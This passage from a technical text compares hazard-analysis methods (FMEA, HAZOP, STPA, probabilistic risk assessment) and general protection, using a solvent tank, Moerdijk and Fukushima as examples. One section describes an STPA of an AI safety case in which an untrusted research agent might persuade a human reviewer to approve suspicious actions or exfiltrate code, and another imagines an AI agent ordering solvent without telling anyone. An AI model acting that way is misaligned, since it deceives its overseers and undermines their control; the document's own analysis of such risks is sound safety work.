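The last row contains the missing scenario. The team can consider it without assuming that any part fails, because "other than" applies to the liquid as well as to the equipment. But the guide word only prompts the team to think of a different liquid. Someone still has to realise what that would do to the gauge's reading. Otherwise, the team may write "product out of specification" in the last column and move on.

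A HAZOP depends heavily on who takes part. A team usually has at least five members, including a designer, someone who will operate the plant and someone who will maintain it. The leader should know this type of process but be independent of the design team. The international standard for the method, IEC 61882, calls for intuition, good judgement and a frank atmosphere.

The search ends when the team has applied every guide word to every relevant property at every node. Seven guide words and five properties give 35 combinations per node, a few of them meaningless, such as "reverse temperature". A medium-sized chemical plant with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping needs around 40 meetings. The team cannot keep all of a node in mind if it is too large, but nodes that are too small fill the meetings with trivial repetition, and the team stops concentrating.

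### An explosion with working safety equipment

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) uses the accident to show what a list of component failures can leave out.

The plant was restarting after a short stop to replace the catalyst pellets. To warm up the reactor, the operators ran ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, through it. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the pellets. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the catalyst had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests.

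The two did react, producing heat and gas, and the pressure began to swing. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots, and the operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a start-up. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added more heat.

Then the liquid in a neighbouring vessel rose too high. An automatic system closed the line to the flare, the tower where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. The system worked as designed, but the closed line also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor burst. The blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite.

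According to Leveson, no physical safeguard at Moerdijk failed before the reactor itself gave way. An FMEA of the flare line would include the valve not closing when liquid rises as a failure mode. At Moerdijk the valve did close to keep liquid out of the flare, which was dangerous at that moment because it disabled part of the protection against pressure.

As with the lighter solvent, somebody changed the catalyst, and an assumption that had once been true became false without any part breaking. The change had caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, though special conditions had prevented an explosion there. Leveson developed the method she recommends for such cases and knew how this accident had ended, so her analysis illustrates the method's purpose but can't show that a team would have found the problem beforehand.

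### Control loops and unsafe actions

Leveson's method is *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA). Analysts who use it treat safety as a matter of control, so they look for decisions and commands that could put a system into a dangerous state, whether or not anything has failed.

The basic unit is a control loop. A *controller*, which may be software, a person or a department, sends commands called *control actions* to a process and receives *feedback* about it. The controller also has a *process model*, its internal picture of the process's state. An operator's process model is a belief, while a computer's may be a single stored value.

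*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates the loop with NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed in 1999 because its sensors registered vibration from its unfolding legs as a landing. This false touchdown signal was the feedback. It gave the computer a process model in which the spacecraft was on the ground, so the computer sent the control action to shut off the engines. According to the STPA handbook, the lander was still 40 metres up. Engineers knew that the legs produced such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, so the program worked as specified.

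An STPA has four steps.

**Losses and hazards.** The tank's owners decide which losses they want to prevent, in this case death or injury and damage to the plant. The hazard is solvent outside the tank. The analysts restate the hazard as a constraint, "solvent must stay inside the tank", and add another for when that fails, "if solvent escapes, someone must detect it and limit the harm". Neither constraint mentions a float switch or a wall, because naming a solution might lead the engineers to settle on it too early. The method also works for losses unrelated to injury. In a training exercise about a chemical reactor, Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists being unable to make the product as a hazard, alongside the release of a toxic chemical.

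**The control structure.** The analysts draw the control loops. At the tank, the shut-off and the operator can both stop the pump, and both rely on the gauge for feedback, so the drawing already shows their shared weakness. The analysts can add the plant manager, who writes the operator's instructions, and the purchasing department, which chooses the liquid. Leveson's diagram for Moerdijk extends to Shell's management and the Dutch regulators.

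**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the shut-off's command to stop the pump, they might write:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The shut-off does not stop the pump when the tank is 95 per cent full |
| The controller gives the command | The shut-off stops the pump abruptly at full flow, and the surge bursts a hose |
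| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The shut-off stops the pump after the tank has begun to overflow |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | The shut-off releases the pump while the tank is still full |

Each entry has to name the circumstances that make the action unsafe, and the handbook requires these to be the actual circumstances, not what the controller believes them to be. The first entry therefore says "when the tank is 95 per cent full", not "when the gauge reads 95 per cent". With the lighter solvent, the gauge never reads 95 per cent, so the second wording would describe a situation that never arises.

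STPA is a worst-case method, so the analysts keep an entry even if another safeguard would probably prevent the harm. For example, they include a shut-off that does nothing even when an operator is present. Every entry must also lead to a hazard on the list. If the analysts find an important unsafe action that doesn't, the list is missing a hazard, and they go back to the first step.

**Loss scenarios.** For each unsafe action, the analysts ask why it might happen. The shut-off might jam, its setting might be wrong, or it might have a false process model, in which the tank is only 90 per cent full. The analysts then have to explain where the false model came from. The handbook's possible reasons include broken sensors, delays, lost signals, sensors that measure the wrong thing, and sensors that report correct but misleading information, such as a pressure gauge under a lighter liquid.

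They also consider commands that a controller gives correctly but that have no effect. The shut-off may send its signal while a worn switch keeps the pump powered.

A team that included the purchasing department in its diagram could find the lighter-solvent hazard another way. Ordering solvent is a control action, and it is unsafe if the department orders a lighter solvent while the gauge is still set for the old one. The department might do that because of missing feedback, since nobody told the buyers that the density mattered. The resulting safeguard would be a rule about purchases, which a team that drew only the pump and the gauge would have no reason to propose.

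Analysts therefore need imagination to decide how far to extend the drawing and to think of circumstances in which an action could be unsafe. The handbook says that the four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but there is no such proof for the circumstances, so a team has to come up with "at full flow" or "while the tank is still full" itself. The scenarios in the last step require the most imagination. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), Thomas proposes a formal structure for them, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

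The analysts have finished when they have checked every control action against the four types and explained every unsafe one. They keep improbable scenarios because the basic method does not use probabilities. The result is complete only for the level of detail in the drawing. When the engineers add a second pump or replace the operator with software, the analysts redraw the loops and repeat the later steps.

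### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

A driverless car can meet so many situations that its engineers cannot rely on analysis alone. ISO 21448, the standard for cars that cause harm without malfunctioning, therefore uses both analysis and testing to find hazards. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. The standard covers only road vehicles, but the same scheme can be applied to the tank.

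| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The usual solvent arrives and the pump stops at 95 per cent | The gauge sticks and the tank overflows |
| **Unknown** | A slightly heavier solvent arrives and the pump stops early | A lighter solvent arrives and the tank overflows |

The developers try to shrink both groups of unsafe scenarios. They change the design to address the known ones, or restrict where and when the car may drive. They also search for unknown unsafe scenarios, which they can fix once they have found them.

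Engineers look for design weaknesses that are harmless most of the time, which the standard calls functional insufficiencies, and for the triggering conditions that combine with them to cause harm. For example, a camera's poor performance in glare is a functional insufficiency, and a low sun behind a pedestrian is a triggering condition. At the tank, the insufficiency is a level sensor that is accurate for only one liquid density, and the trigger is a delivery of a less dense liquid. Engineers can use HAZOP or STPA to look for both.

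Engineers can also use a computer to search for hazards. They simulate a car in a traffic situation where they can vary conditions such as a pedestrian's speed or the amount of rain. A program runs the simulation and measures how close the car came to a collision. It then changes the conditions slightly, keeps the changes that reduced the gap, and repeats the process until the car hits something or the program reaches its time limit.

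The tank shows why this can work. If d is the density of the liquid relative to the one the gauge was set for, the gauge reads 95 per cent when the real level is 95/d per cent. With a solvent 3 per cent lighter than usual, the pump stops at about 98 per cent and nothing spills. The same happens if the usual solvent arrives about 25 degrees warmer, because a typical solvent expands by roughly 3 per cent over that range. If a lighter solvent also arrives warm, d is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, and the tank overflows because the pump would stop only at 101 per cent.

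An engineer who varied one condition at a time would find both changes harmless. But each change raised the final level, so a program that scored runs by that level would soon try them together.

However, the program can vary only what the engineers built into the simulation. If they had programmed the gauge to report the level, without modelling the pressure, no run could show this failure. The choice of conditions therefore plays the same role as guide words in a HAZOP. The engineers also have to confirm important failures on a real car, since some may come from errors in the simulation.

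This kind of search is good for finding failures but gives little information about how often they happen. The program is designed to seek out dangerous situations, so its collision rate differs from the rate on real journeys. To estimate the real rate, the developers need tests that resemble ordinary use, including drives on public roads.

Such tests also help developers decide when to stop. Before testing, they set a criterion, such as fewer than one dangerous event of a certain kind per million kilometres. By the 3/n rule, they would need three million kilometres without such an event to support it. The standard does not specify the criterion, so developers must choose and justify it themselves. It also calls for monitoring the cars for unknown scenarios as long as they are in use, because roads and traffic change.

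### Risk assessment for general-purpose AI

Engineers cannot take apart a general-purpose AI system's neural network and look up the failure rate of each piece, and they often do not know what the system will be able to do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, proposes a version of probabilistic risk assessment for such systems and includes a workbook for assessors to fill in.

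Suppose the owners of the tank let a general-purpose AI agent run it at night. The agent reads the gauge, operates the pump and orders solvent. In place of parts, the assessors work through "aspects" of the system, in four categories:

| Category | Question about the agent |
|---|---|
| Capabilities: what it can do | Could it plan far enough ahead to reset the shut-off every time it trips? |
| Domain knowledge: what it knows about | Does it understand how the gauge works? |
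| Affordances: what it can reach and use | Can it change the shut-off's settings or choose another supplier? |
| Impact domains: what it could harm | Could a spill reach workers, a river or the public? |

The categories divide into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues derive the upper levels from general reasoning about how an intelligent system acts on the world. The individual hazards are only examples, and assessors have to add those that fit their own system. They can draw on catalogues of AI incidents, lists of methods that computer attackers use, specialists, or suggestions from a language model that a person then sorts.

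To add to the list, the assessors take one aspect of the system, imagine it at its highest plausible level, hold the rest constant, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They ask separately what harm the system could cause by doing something well and by doing it badly. Finally, they ask whether pairs of aspects that are harmless separately could cause harm together.

Analysts can find the lighter-solvent scenario by asking these questions. The agent might be excellent at finding cheap suppliers but have no knowledge of the gauge. It would then order a lighter solvent to save money, and the tank would overflow. Wisakanto and colleagues stress such uneven abilities because AI systems are often very good at one task and poor at a closely related one.

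Next, the assessors describe step by step how the harm would come about. They work forward from the aspect, as in an event tree, and backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. They also consult a list of ways harm can spread or grow. One is correlation, when many users depend on the same system. If a hundred plants used the same agent, they might all order the same solvent in the same week.

Then they estimate how likely the scenario is by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the agent finds a cheaper, lighter solvent this year, a one in ten chance that it then orders it without telling anyone, and a one in four chance that the tank then overflows before somebody notices. The result is

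0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 1 in 200 per year

Test results can support such figures. If testers got past one of the system's safety filters in 30 per cent of their attempts, the assessors could consider how closely the test resembled real use, then use that rate as partial evidence for the step in which somebody gets past the filter.

The assessors report the 1 in 200 estimate as one of nine likelihood bands rather than as a precise number. The bands run from greater than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. They also place the scenario in one of six severity bands, from minor harm to a global catastrophe. A table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. If several people assess the system, they first make their estimates separately. If these differ widely, they compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion.

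The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so averaging cannot hide one very serious scenario. However, the number of scenarios does not raise the score, and a hundred scenarios at level 4 still produce a 4. A separate table shows how many scenarios the assessors placed in each combination of likelihood and severity.

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They acknowledge that the workbook's examples may narrow assessors' thinking, that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective, and that the method cannot fully deal with risks nobody has thought of. When they described the workbook, it was an early version in its first user tests.

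Assessors largely use their own judgement to decide when to end the search. Before starting, they choose how detailed the assessment will be, from a quick look at broad groups to a study of single aspects and their interactions. Within each aspect, they decide when they have considered enough scenarios, because Wisakanto and colleagues hold that the right criterion depends on the aspect, the purpose of the assessment and the information available. They must write down why they stopped before they move on. Two teams could stop at very different points, but a reviewer who reads both explanations can see which team did not consider a particular hazard, such as a solvent.

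## How much the methods find and miss

A team that completes an FMEA or a HAZOP still doesn't know how many hazards it missed. Researchers have tried to find out by having more than one team analyze the same system, or by comparing a team's list of hazards with what actually went wrong.

### One process, two teams

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe a 2009 experiment at two teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. They invited 70 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff, and the 14 who took part formed two teams. Each team carried out its own FMEA of the same process, the prescribing, giving and monitoring of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

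Each team listed 50 ways the process could fail. Only 17 appeared on both lists, so each team missed two-thirds of what the other found. The teams also gave the failures very different scores for severity and difficulty of detection. As a result, the products of their scores differed, and the teams would have tackled different problems first.

Multiplying such scores can mislead even a team that agrees on them. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for frequency and 8 for detection has a product of 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8, although the second does far more harm when it happens. One extra point for severity adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second.

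### Estimating what both teams missed

Comparing the two lists also gives a rough idea of how many hazards neither team found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about a quarter of all the fish.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 35, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's hazards. If it also found a quarter of all the hazards, its 35 imply a total of 140. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ items and share m of them, the estimated total is

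N ≈ n₁ × n₂/m = 40 × 35/10 = 140

Together the teams found 40 + 35 − 10 = 65 hazards, so about 75 of the estimated 140 remain to be found. The estimate is rough because it depends on the small number of hazards that both teams found. If they had shared 7 hazards instead of 10, the estimated total would be 200, and if they had shared 13, it would be 108.

For the two hospital teams, the formula gives 50 × 50/17, or about 147 possible failures. They listed 83 between them, which leaves 64.

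The true number is probably higher. The formula assumes that a hazard the first team found is no easier for the second team to find than any other. In practice, some hazards are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to see. Suppose a plant has 60 obvious hazards, which a team has a 1 in 2 chance of finding, and 200 obscure ones, which it has a 1 in 20 chance of finding. On average, two teams would get these results:

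| Hazards | Number | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Obscure | 200 | 10 | 0.5 |
| All | 260 | 40 | 15.5 |

The estimated total is 40 × 40/15.5, or about 103. The teams would conclude that about 39 hazards remained unfound, when the true number was about 195. The estimate is too low because both teams tend to find the same obvious hazards, and the formula gives a lower total when their findings overlap more.

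The size of the error depends on how closely the teams' strengths match. If p and q are the two teams' chances of finding a given hazard, and p̄ and q̄ are their averages over all the hazards, the estimate comes out at about

N/(1 + cov(p, q)/(p̄ × q̄))

Here cov(p, q) is the covariance, which is positive if the hazards that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other. If the teams look in different places, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. A team of electricians and a team of chemists might find no hazards in common, and the formula would then give no finite total.

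### What two workshops left out

A study of clinics in north London shows how two teams can miss the same hazards. Pharmacists at the clinics manage patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods by running a workshop for each on the same day, with the same facilitators. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and no participant attended both.

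One group used a version of FMEA designed for healthcare and found 72 risks in six hours, which included a lunch break. The other group found 61 risks in two hours using the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through a process and asks what would happen if each step went wrong.

Comparing the lists required judgement, and two researchers who matched the items independently agreed only moderately, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One list might contain "unaware of patient transport needs" where the other had a broader entry about patients' special requirements, so the researchers added a category for partial matches. Of the 61 SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the FMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. The FMEA group gave the highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. None of these had a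 full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match.

Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that there were 190 risks in total, of which the workshops had found about 110. Their figures would give a total of about 260 if only full matches counted, and about 150 if partial matches counted as full ones.

Earlier work at the clinics had found risks that both workshops missed. Investigations of past incidents had identified poor communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics take blood samples. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the issue aside because it did not fit the procedure.

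Both workshops used the same diagram of the clinics' tasks, which covered only what the clinics controlled. Risks outside the diagram were therefore very unlikely to be on either list, and the estimate of 190 gives almost no information about how many of them there were.

The two lists overlapped by about a third. The two hospital teams' lists overlapped by about as much, even though both teams had used the same method. The comparison is loose because the two studies matched items differently, but it suggests that a list may depend as much on who makes it as on the method. The clinic study cannot separate these two effects because only one group used each method.

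### Lists and reported incidents

Shebl and colleagues also compared the hospital teams' lists with incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. They found 22 incidents involving the two antibiotics. Thirteen were of a type that the teams had listed. In seven of the other nine, a patient had missed a dose, and in two, a doctor had prescribed the wrong route into the body for the drug.

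The lists missed nine of the 22 incidents (41 per cent), although with so few incidents the underlying figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. The nine incidents came from two gaps in the lists. One was "the patient does not receive a dose", the failure that staff reported most often, which was not among the 83 different failures the teams had written down. If either team had included it, the lists would have covered 20 of the 22 incidents.

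The missed doses were already in the hospitals' database when the teams met, so somebody could have found them by reading it. In another check that was almost as simple, three senior doctors who had not taken part looked at the finished lists, and one noticed that important failures were missing, such as not checking for allergies.

Reported incidents are an imperfect test of a list because staff do not report everything, and they may report a missed dose more readily than a mistake of their own. The incidents that matched the teams' lists had caused little or no harm, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the lists covered rare disasters. It also cannot show whether the other items on the lists were realistic, because a failure may be possible even if nobody reported it in three years.

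### STPA and the older methods

Leveson and other supporters of STPA say it finds hazards that older methods miss, especially those in which no part breaks. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested STPA against FMEA and fault trees with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Three groups of seven students each used all three methods, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of other aircraft. They had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each analysis.

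The groups had to identify safety requirements, which are things the software must do, or avoid doing, to prevent harm.

| Method | Share of requirements | Share of types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The STPA groups did best on both measures but took the longest. They found about 36 per cent more requirements than the FMEA groups in 23 per cent more time, so they found only about 10 per cent more per minute.

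Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of correct answers found. They had no list of correct answers, so they divided the number of requirements each method produced by the total from all the methods. The three shares add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods was counted twice. The figures therefore show which groups wrote down the most requirements, and a method could score well if it led students to split one requirement into several.

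The second measure may favour STPA because the list of types came partly from Leveson's own book. The sample is also small, since the 21 students produced only nine group reports, three for each method. Beginners' results may not carry over to experienced engineers.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues found much less difference in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017). They studied a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. Their FMEA produced 21 hazards, and an STPA published by Sulaman and others in 2014 had produced 22. Thirteen FMEA hazards matched 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to cover two FMEA hazards each. That left eight hazards found only with FMEA and 11 only with STPA.

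Sulaman and colleagues concluded that FMEA and STPA gave similar results. Software hazards were about equally common on both lists, although critics often say that FMEA handles software badly. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing signals. Neither analysis found a hazard caused by human error. The researchers suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but it relies on a driver to react to its warning. A single case cannot show how another team would have done with either method.

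The result most favourable to STPA comes from a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant. Leveson considers the study the most scientific comparison with HAZOP so far. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP of its carbon dioxide removal section and recommended 436 actions. The team missed that a valve supplying seal gas needed to close when the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shut down. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

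A second team, which knew nothing of the fire, then analysed the same section with STPA, using only information from before the plant opened. It identified the causes of the fire and recommended changes that would have prevented it. According to Leveson, this team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, less than half the time and less familiarity with the plant.

This is impressive, but the comparison uses an accident that the HAZOP was already known to have missed, so the STPA team could only do better or equally badly. A fair test would also include accidents that a HAZOP had helped to prevent, to see whether an STPA team would have found those. Leveson also doesn't report how many recommendations the STPA team made. If there were thousands, it would be less surprising that they included the right one, and the plant might not have acted on it.

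Leveson developed STPA, so she has an interest in the outcome, but she raises a fair objection to studies with the opposite result. She says published comparisons often match expert HAZOP teams with STPA beginners and use very simple systems. The Stuttgart students were beginners in nearly everything, which at least made that comparison more even.

### An STPA of an AI safety argument

According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), companies that develop advanced AI do not describe any systematic method for finding hazards in their safety frameworks. Mylius tried STPA on a published example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In the example, a company uses an AI agent for its own research but does not fully trust it. Other software and human reviewers check the agent's work, partly to stop it from sending confidential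 code outside the company.

Mylius drew the control structure, including the staff responsible for the safeguards, and identified 18 hazards. He then took one hazard through the remaining steps and examined four unsafe control actions in detail.

Several of the causes he found lie outside the AI system. Managers under commercial pressure might delay a shutdown so that important research could continue, and security staff might lack the authority to overrule them. The agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve something suspicious. He also found technical causes, including a safeguard that could fail without anyone noticing because nothing checked whether it had worked.

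These are sensible additions, and a company could act on them, but they do not show how much STPA contributed. The safety case was a sketch and was never meant to be exhaustive, so almost any careful reader might have found something to add. Mylius had no second team examine the same argument with another method or without one, and he accepts that other systematic approaches might find the same causes. He chose the four unsafe actions to illustrate a range of problems, not because they were the most important. He also worked from a published description, and a real company's safeguards would differ from it.

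Mylius proposes a trial that could provide better evidence. One or two people at an AI company would apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with what the company's existing methods had found, and record the time it took. He cites a similar trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an existing service. Google's account says that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made after the incidents, and one of the account's two authors, Thomas, co-wrote the STPA handbook.

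### Language models as analysts

Mylius also thinks that a systematic method makes it easier to give part of the work to a language model. The method divides the analysis into small tasks and records how each result follows from the last, so people can check the model's answers. He cites a related 2025 study by Graydon and Lehman on using language models to write and assess safety arguments, which concluded that such uses should be considered experimental until further research shows that they work. Mylius expects newer models to be more reliable, but he does not measure how many hazards a model misses or how many of its suggestions are wrong.

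Both numbers matter because a model can produce suggestions much faster than people can check them. Suppose a model suggests 200 hazards for a plant and an engineer needs 15 minutes to check each one, or 50 hours in all. If 20 are real hazards that the engineers had missed, each takes two and a half hours to find, which is probably worth the time. If only two are, each takes 25 hours, and a tired engineer may mistakenly reject one of them along with the other 198.

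Engineers cannot estimate how many hazards a model missed by running it twice and comparing the lists. Both runs would tend to produce the hazards that are easiest to detect with that model, so the lists would overlap heavily and the estimated total would be far too low. Comparing the model's list with one that people wrote independently would be more informative, though both lists may still omit some of the same hazards.

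### Whether to combine methods

Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods together with records of past incidents. Few hospitals seem to do this when they analyse radiotherapy. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used only one method and 12 used two.

In each comparison, a second analysis found many items that the first had missed. The second hospital team, using the same method as the first, added 33 failures to the first team's 50. At the London clinics, the SWIFT group added about 38 risks to the FMEA group's 72, and for the car system, STPA added 11 hazards to FMEA's 21. Repeating a method therefore added as much in these studies as changing it did. None of them tested whether a second team finds more with a new method than with the old one, so they are stronger evidence for using a second team than for using a second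 method.

A new method should help most if it makes different hazards easy to see. In the example with 60 obvious and 200 obscure hazards, five teams using the same method would together find about 58 of the obvious hazards but only about 45 of the obscure ones. A single team using a method that gave it a 1 in 2 chance of finding each obscure hazard would find about 100 of them. Supporters claim this advantage for STPA, and in one case, the fertiliser plant, a team using it found a hazard that experts had missed.

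The evidence for adding incident records is better. The records contained the missed doses that both hospital teams left out and the communication problems that both clinic workshops left out. However, they cannot help with an accident that has never happened.

A longer list does not in itself make a system safer. The fertiliser plant had a fire despite the HAZOP's 436 recommendations. The FMEA group at the clinics thought 42 of its 72 risks deserved further analysis. A shorter list could prevent more harm if it included the right items and somebody acted on them.

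### What a stronger trial would measure

A stronger trial would need a system with known flaws that the teams had not heard about. Researchers could use real flaws that were discovered only after the system went into service, including some that each method had missed and some that each had caught. They could also plant flaws in a design, which would give them an exact answer key, but planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

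Researchers would also need many more teams. Suppose teams using one method find 40 per cent of the flaws on average, teams using another find 50 per cent, and individual teams typically differ from their method's average by 10 percentage points. Researchers would need about 17 teams per method for a four in five chance of detecting the difference. With five people in each team, that is 170 people, compared with ten in the clinic study. They would also have to assign teams to methods at random and give them equal training and time.

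People who did not know which method had produced a list would then match its items to the flaws, weight each flaw by the harm it could do, and count the false items as well as the misses. *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* describes a similar test on a small scale, in which 18 people from industry and universities modelled aircraft systems with ordinary fault trees and with a newer kind built up from the system's components. The researchers counted correct and incorrect solutions and found no significant difference between the two kinds of tree.

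Even a good trial of this sort would measure only what teams find, not whether their findings lead to changes that make the systems safer. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the systems for years and record which recommendations the owners carried out and what went wrong afterwards.

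## Protection that does not depend on knowing the scenario

Every search for hazards misses some, and one of those may cause an accident before anyone finds it. *General protection* is a safeguard that limits harm from many scenarios, even when nobody knows which one will occur. The wall around the solvent tank holds back a spill whether the gauge stuck, a seam corroded or a forklift hit the side, and its builders did not need to list these causes.

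General protection takes several forms. At the tank, each would cover some scenarios that the analysts never wrote down and miss others.

| Form | Example at the tank | Unlisted scenario it covers | Unlisted scenario it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the dangerous material | Water-based cleaner | Any leak of solvent | A supplier delivers something flammable by mistake |
| Limiting the possible harm | Smaller tank, smaller deliveries | Any spill, since less can escape | A spark at the delivery hose |
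| Safety margin | Stop filling at a reading of 80 per cent | The lighter solvent | A forklift puncture |
| Containment | Wall around the tank | A corroded seam | Vapour that drifts to the road |
| Narrow operating limits | Fill only on cool days with nobody working nearby | Any spill during filling, since fewer people are exposed | A leak at night, when nobody is filling |
| Safe stopping state | The pump stops if it loses power or a signal | A cut cable or a crashed computer | The lighter solvent, since no signal is lost |
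| Detecting unfamiliar conditions | Compare the gauge with the volume pumped | The lighter solvent | A lorry that breaks a pipe before the flow meter |

The safety margin works because it allows for a gauge that reads too low. Stopping at 80 instead of 95 leaves room for a liquid up to 20 per cent lighter, rather than 5 per cent. With the limit at 80, the new solvent, which is 10 per cent lighter, would fill the tank to 89 per cent, even if whoever chose the margin had never thought about density. The lower limit also means that the tank holds 16 per cent less than it would at 95.

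Margins and other precautions tend to wear away because nothing happens when people first neglect them. *Variability* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2019) gives the example of a white storage tank with a little rust. The company puts off repainting it, and some years later the tank is brown and everybody is used to it.

The owners could add a flow meter to detect unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the tank holds 100 cubic metres and starts empty. With the lighter solvent, the gauge shows only 27 cubic metres when the pump has delivered 30. If a difference of three cubic metres stops the pump and calls the operator, filling stops long before an overflow. The operator still has to find the cause, but the alarm works even if nobody foresaw it.

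Every form of protection relies on some assumption about how the harm will arrive. The wall is designed to hold liquid, but much of the harm at Buncefield came from a cloud of vapour. Ale and colleagues mention the fortress of Sedan in France, where no enemy ever breached the 30-metre walls but the powder master's experiments breached the walls of the powder store.

General protection also has side effects. A tank half the size needs twice as many deliveries, each with a hose that can leak. A car that stops because it cannot handle a situation safely lowers its own risk of a crash but can end up blocking a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that later rose to 74, according to Koopman and Widen. Many of these cases involved no dangerous movement.

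Engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard where they can. In *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, Leveson puts eliminating hazards first, then making them rarer, then reducing the harm they do. Hospitals deliver drugs, oxygen and liquid food through tubes. If the connectors for each are different shapes, nobody can join the wrong two, even if they are tired, the light is bad or a label is confusing. Training staff to check each tube prevents only some of the mistakes. However, different connectors cost more than universal ones, and Leveson also recommends having a way to notice and reverse a wrong connection.

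### Portable pumps at nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. When the chain reaction ends, the fuel still gives off about 6 per cent of its former heat, falling to about half a per cent after a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 20 tonnes of water an hour. A fire engine can easily pump that much. The tsunami at Fukushima was much higher than the plant's defences were designed for. It cut the power to the installed cooling equipment, and the crew had to improvise with fire engines and car batteries.

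In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for such a loss. The industry's response is FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". Its planners assume, without specifying a cause, that a plant has lost alternating-current power from both the grid and its own emergency generators, and can't use its normal source of cooling water.

The crew then keeps the fuel cool in three phases. For the first hours it relies on installed equipment, such as batteries and pumps driven by the reactor's steam. Next it connects portable pumps and generators, which the plant keeps on site, to connection points prepared beforehand. After that, more equipment arrives from depots in Memphis and Phoenix, whose staff aim to supply any plant within 24 hours. Plants generally keep one more set of the essential portable equipment than they have reactors, in case a set fails.

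The same pump can help after a tsunami, an ice storm or a fire that destroys the plant's cables. It would have given TEPCO a way to cool the reactors however high the wave was, provided the equipment survived.

That condition makes the protection depend on a list of scenarios again. Planners choosing where to store the pumps have to assume how large an earthquake, flood or storm could be. They can also divide the equipment between buildings far enough apart that one tornado is unlikely to hit both. After Fukushima, American plants recalculated their flood and earthquake hazards, and some found worse ones than their designers had assumed. NRC staff proposed a rule that would have required plants to protect the FLEX equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to leave that requirement out. Unless a plant has done more than the rule requires,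 a flood above the old estimate could disable its installed and portable pumps at the same time.

FLEX also takes time and people. A break in the largest pipe can uncover the fuel within minutes, long before anyone could connect a portable pump. On a wrecked site, even a few hours may not be enough to connect one. At Fukushima, workers had just laid a cable from a power truck to reactor 2 when an explosion at reactor 1 damaged the cable. Some of the water from the fire engines also drained away through other pipes before it reached the fuel.

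Drills can show that a crew can connect the equipment on an intact site, but there is little evidence of how well FLEX would work on a damaged one, because no American reactor has yet had to rely on it to prevent a meltdown. When a storm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid in August 2020, its installed generators worked.

### Asking a person for help

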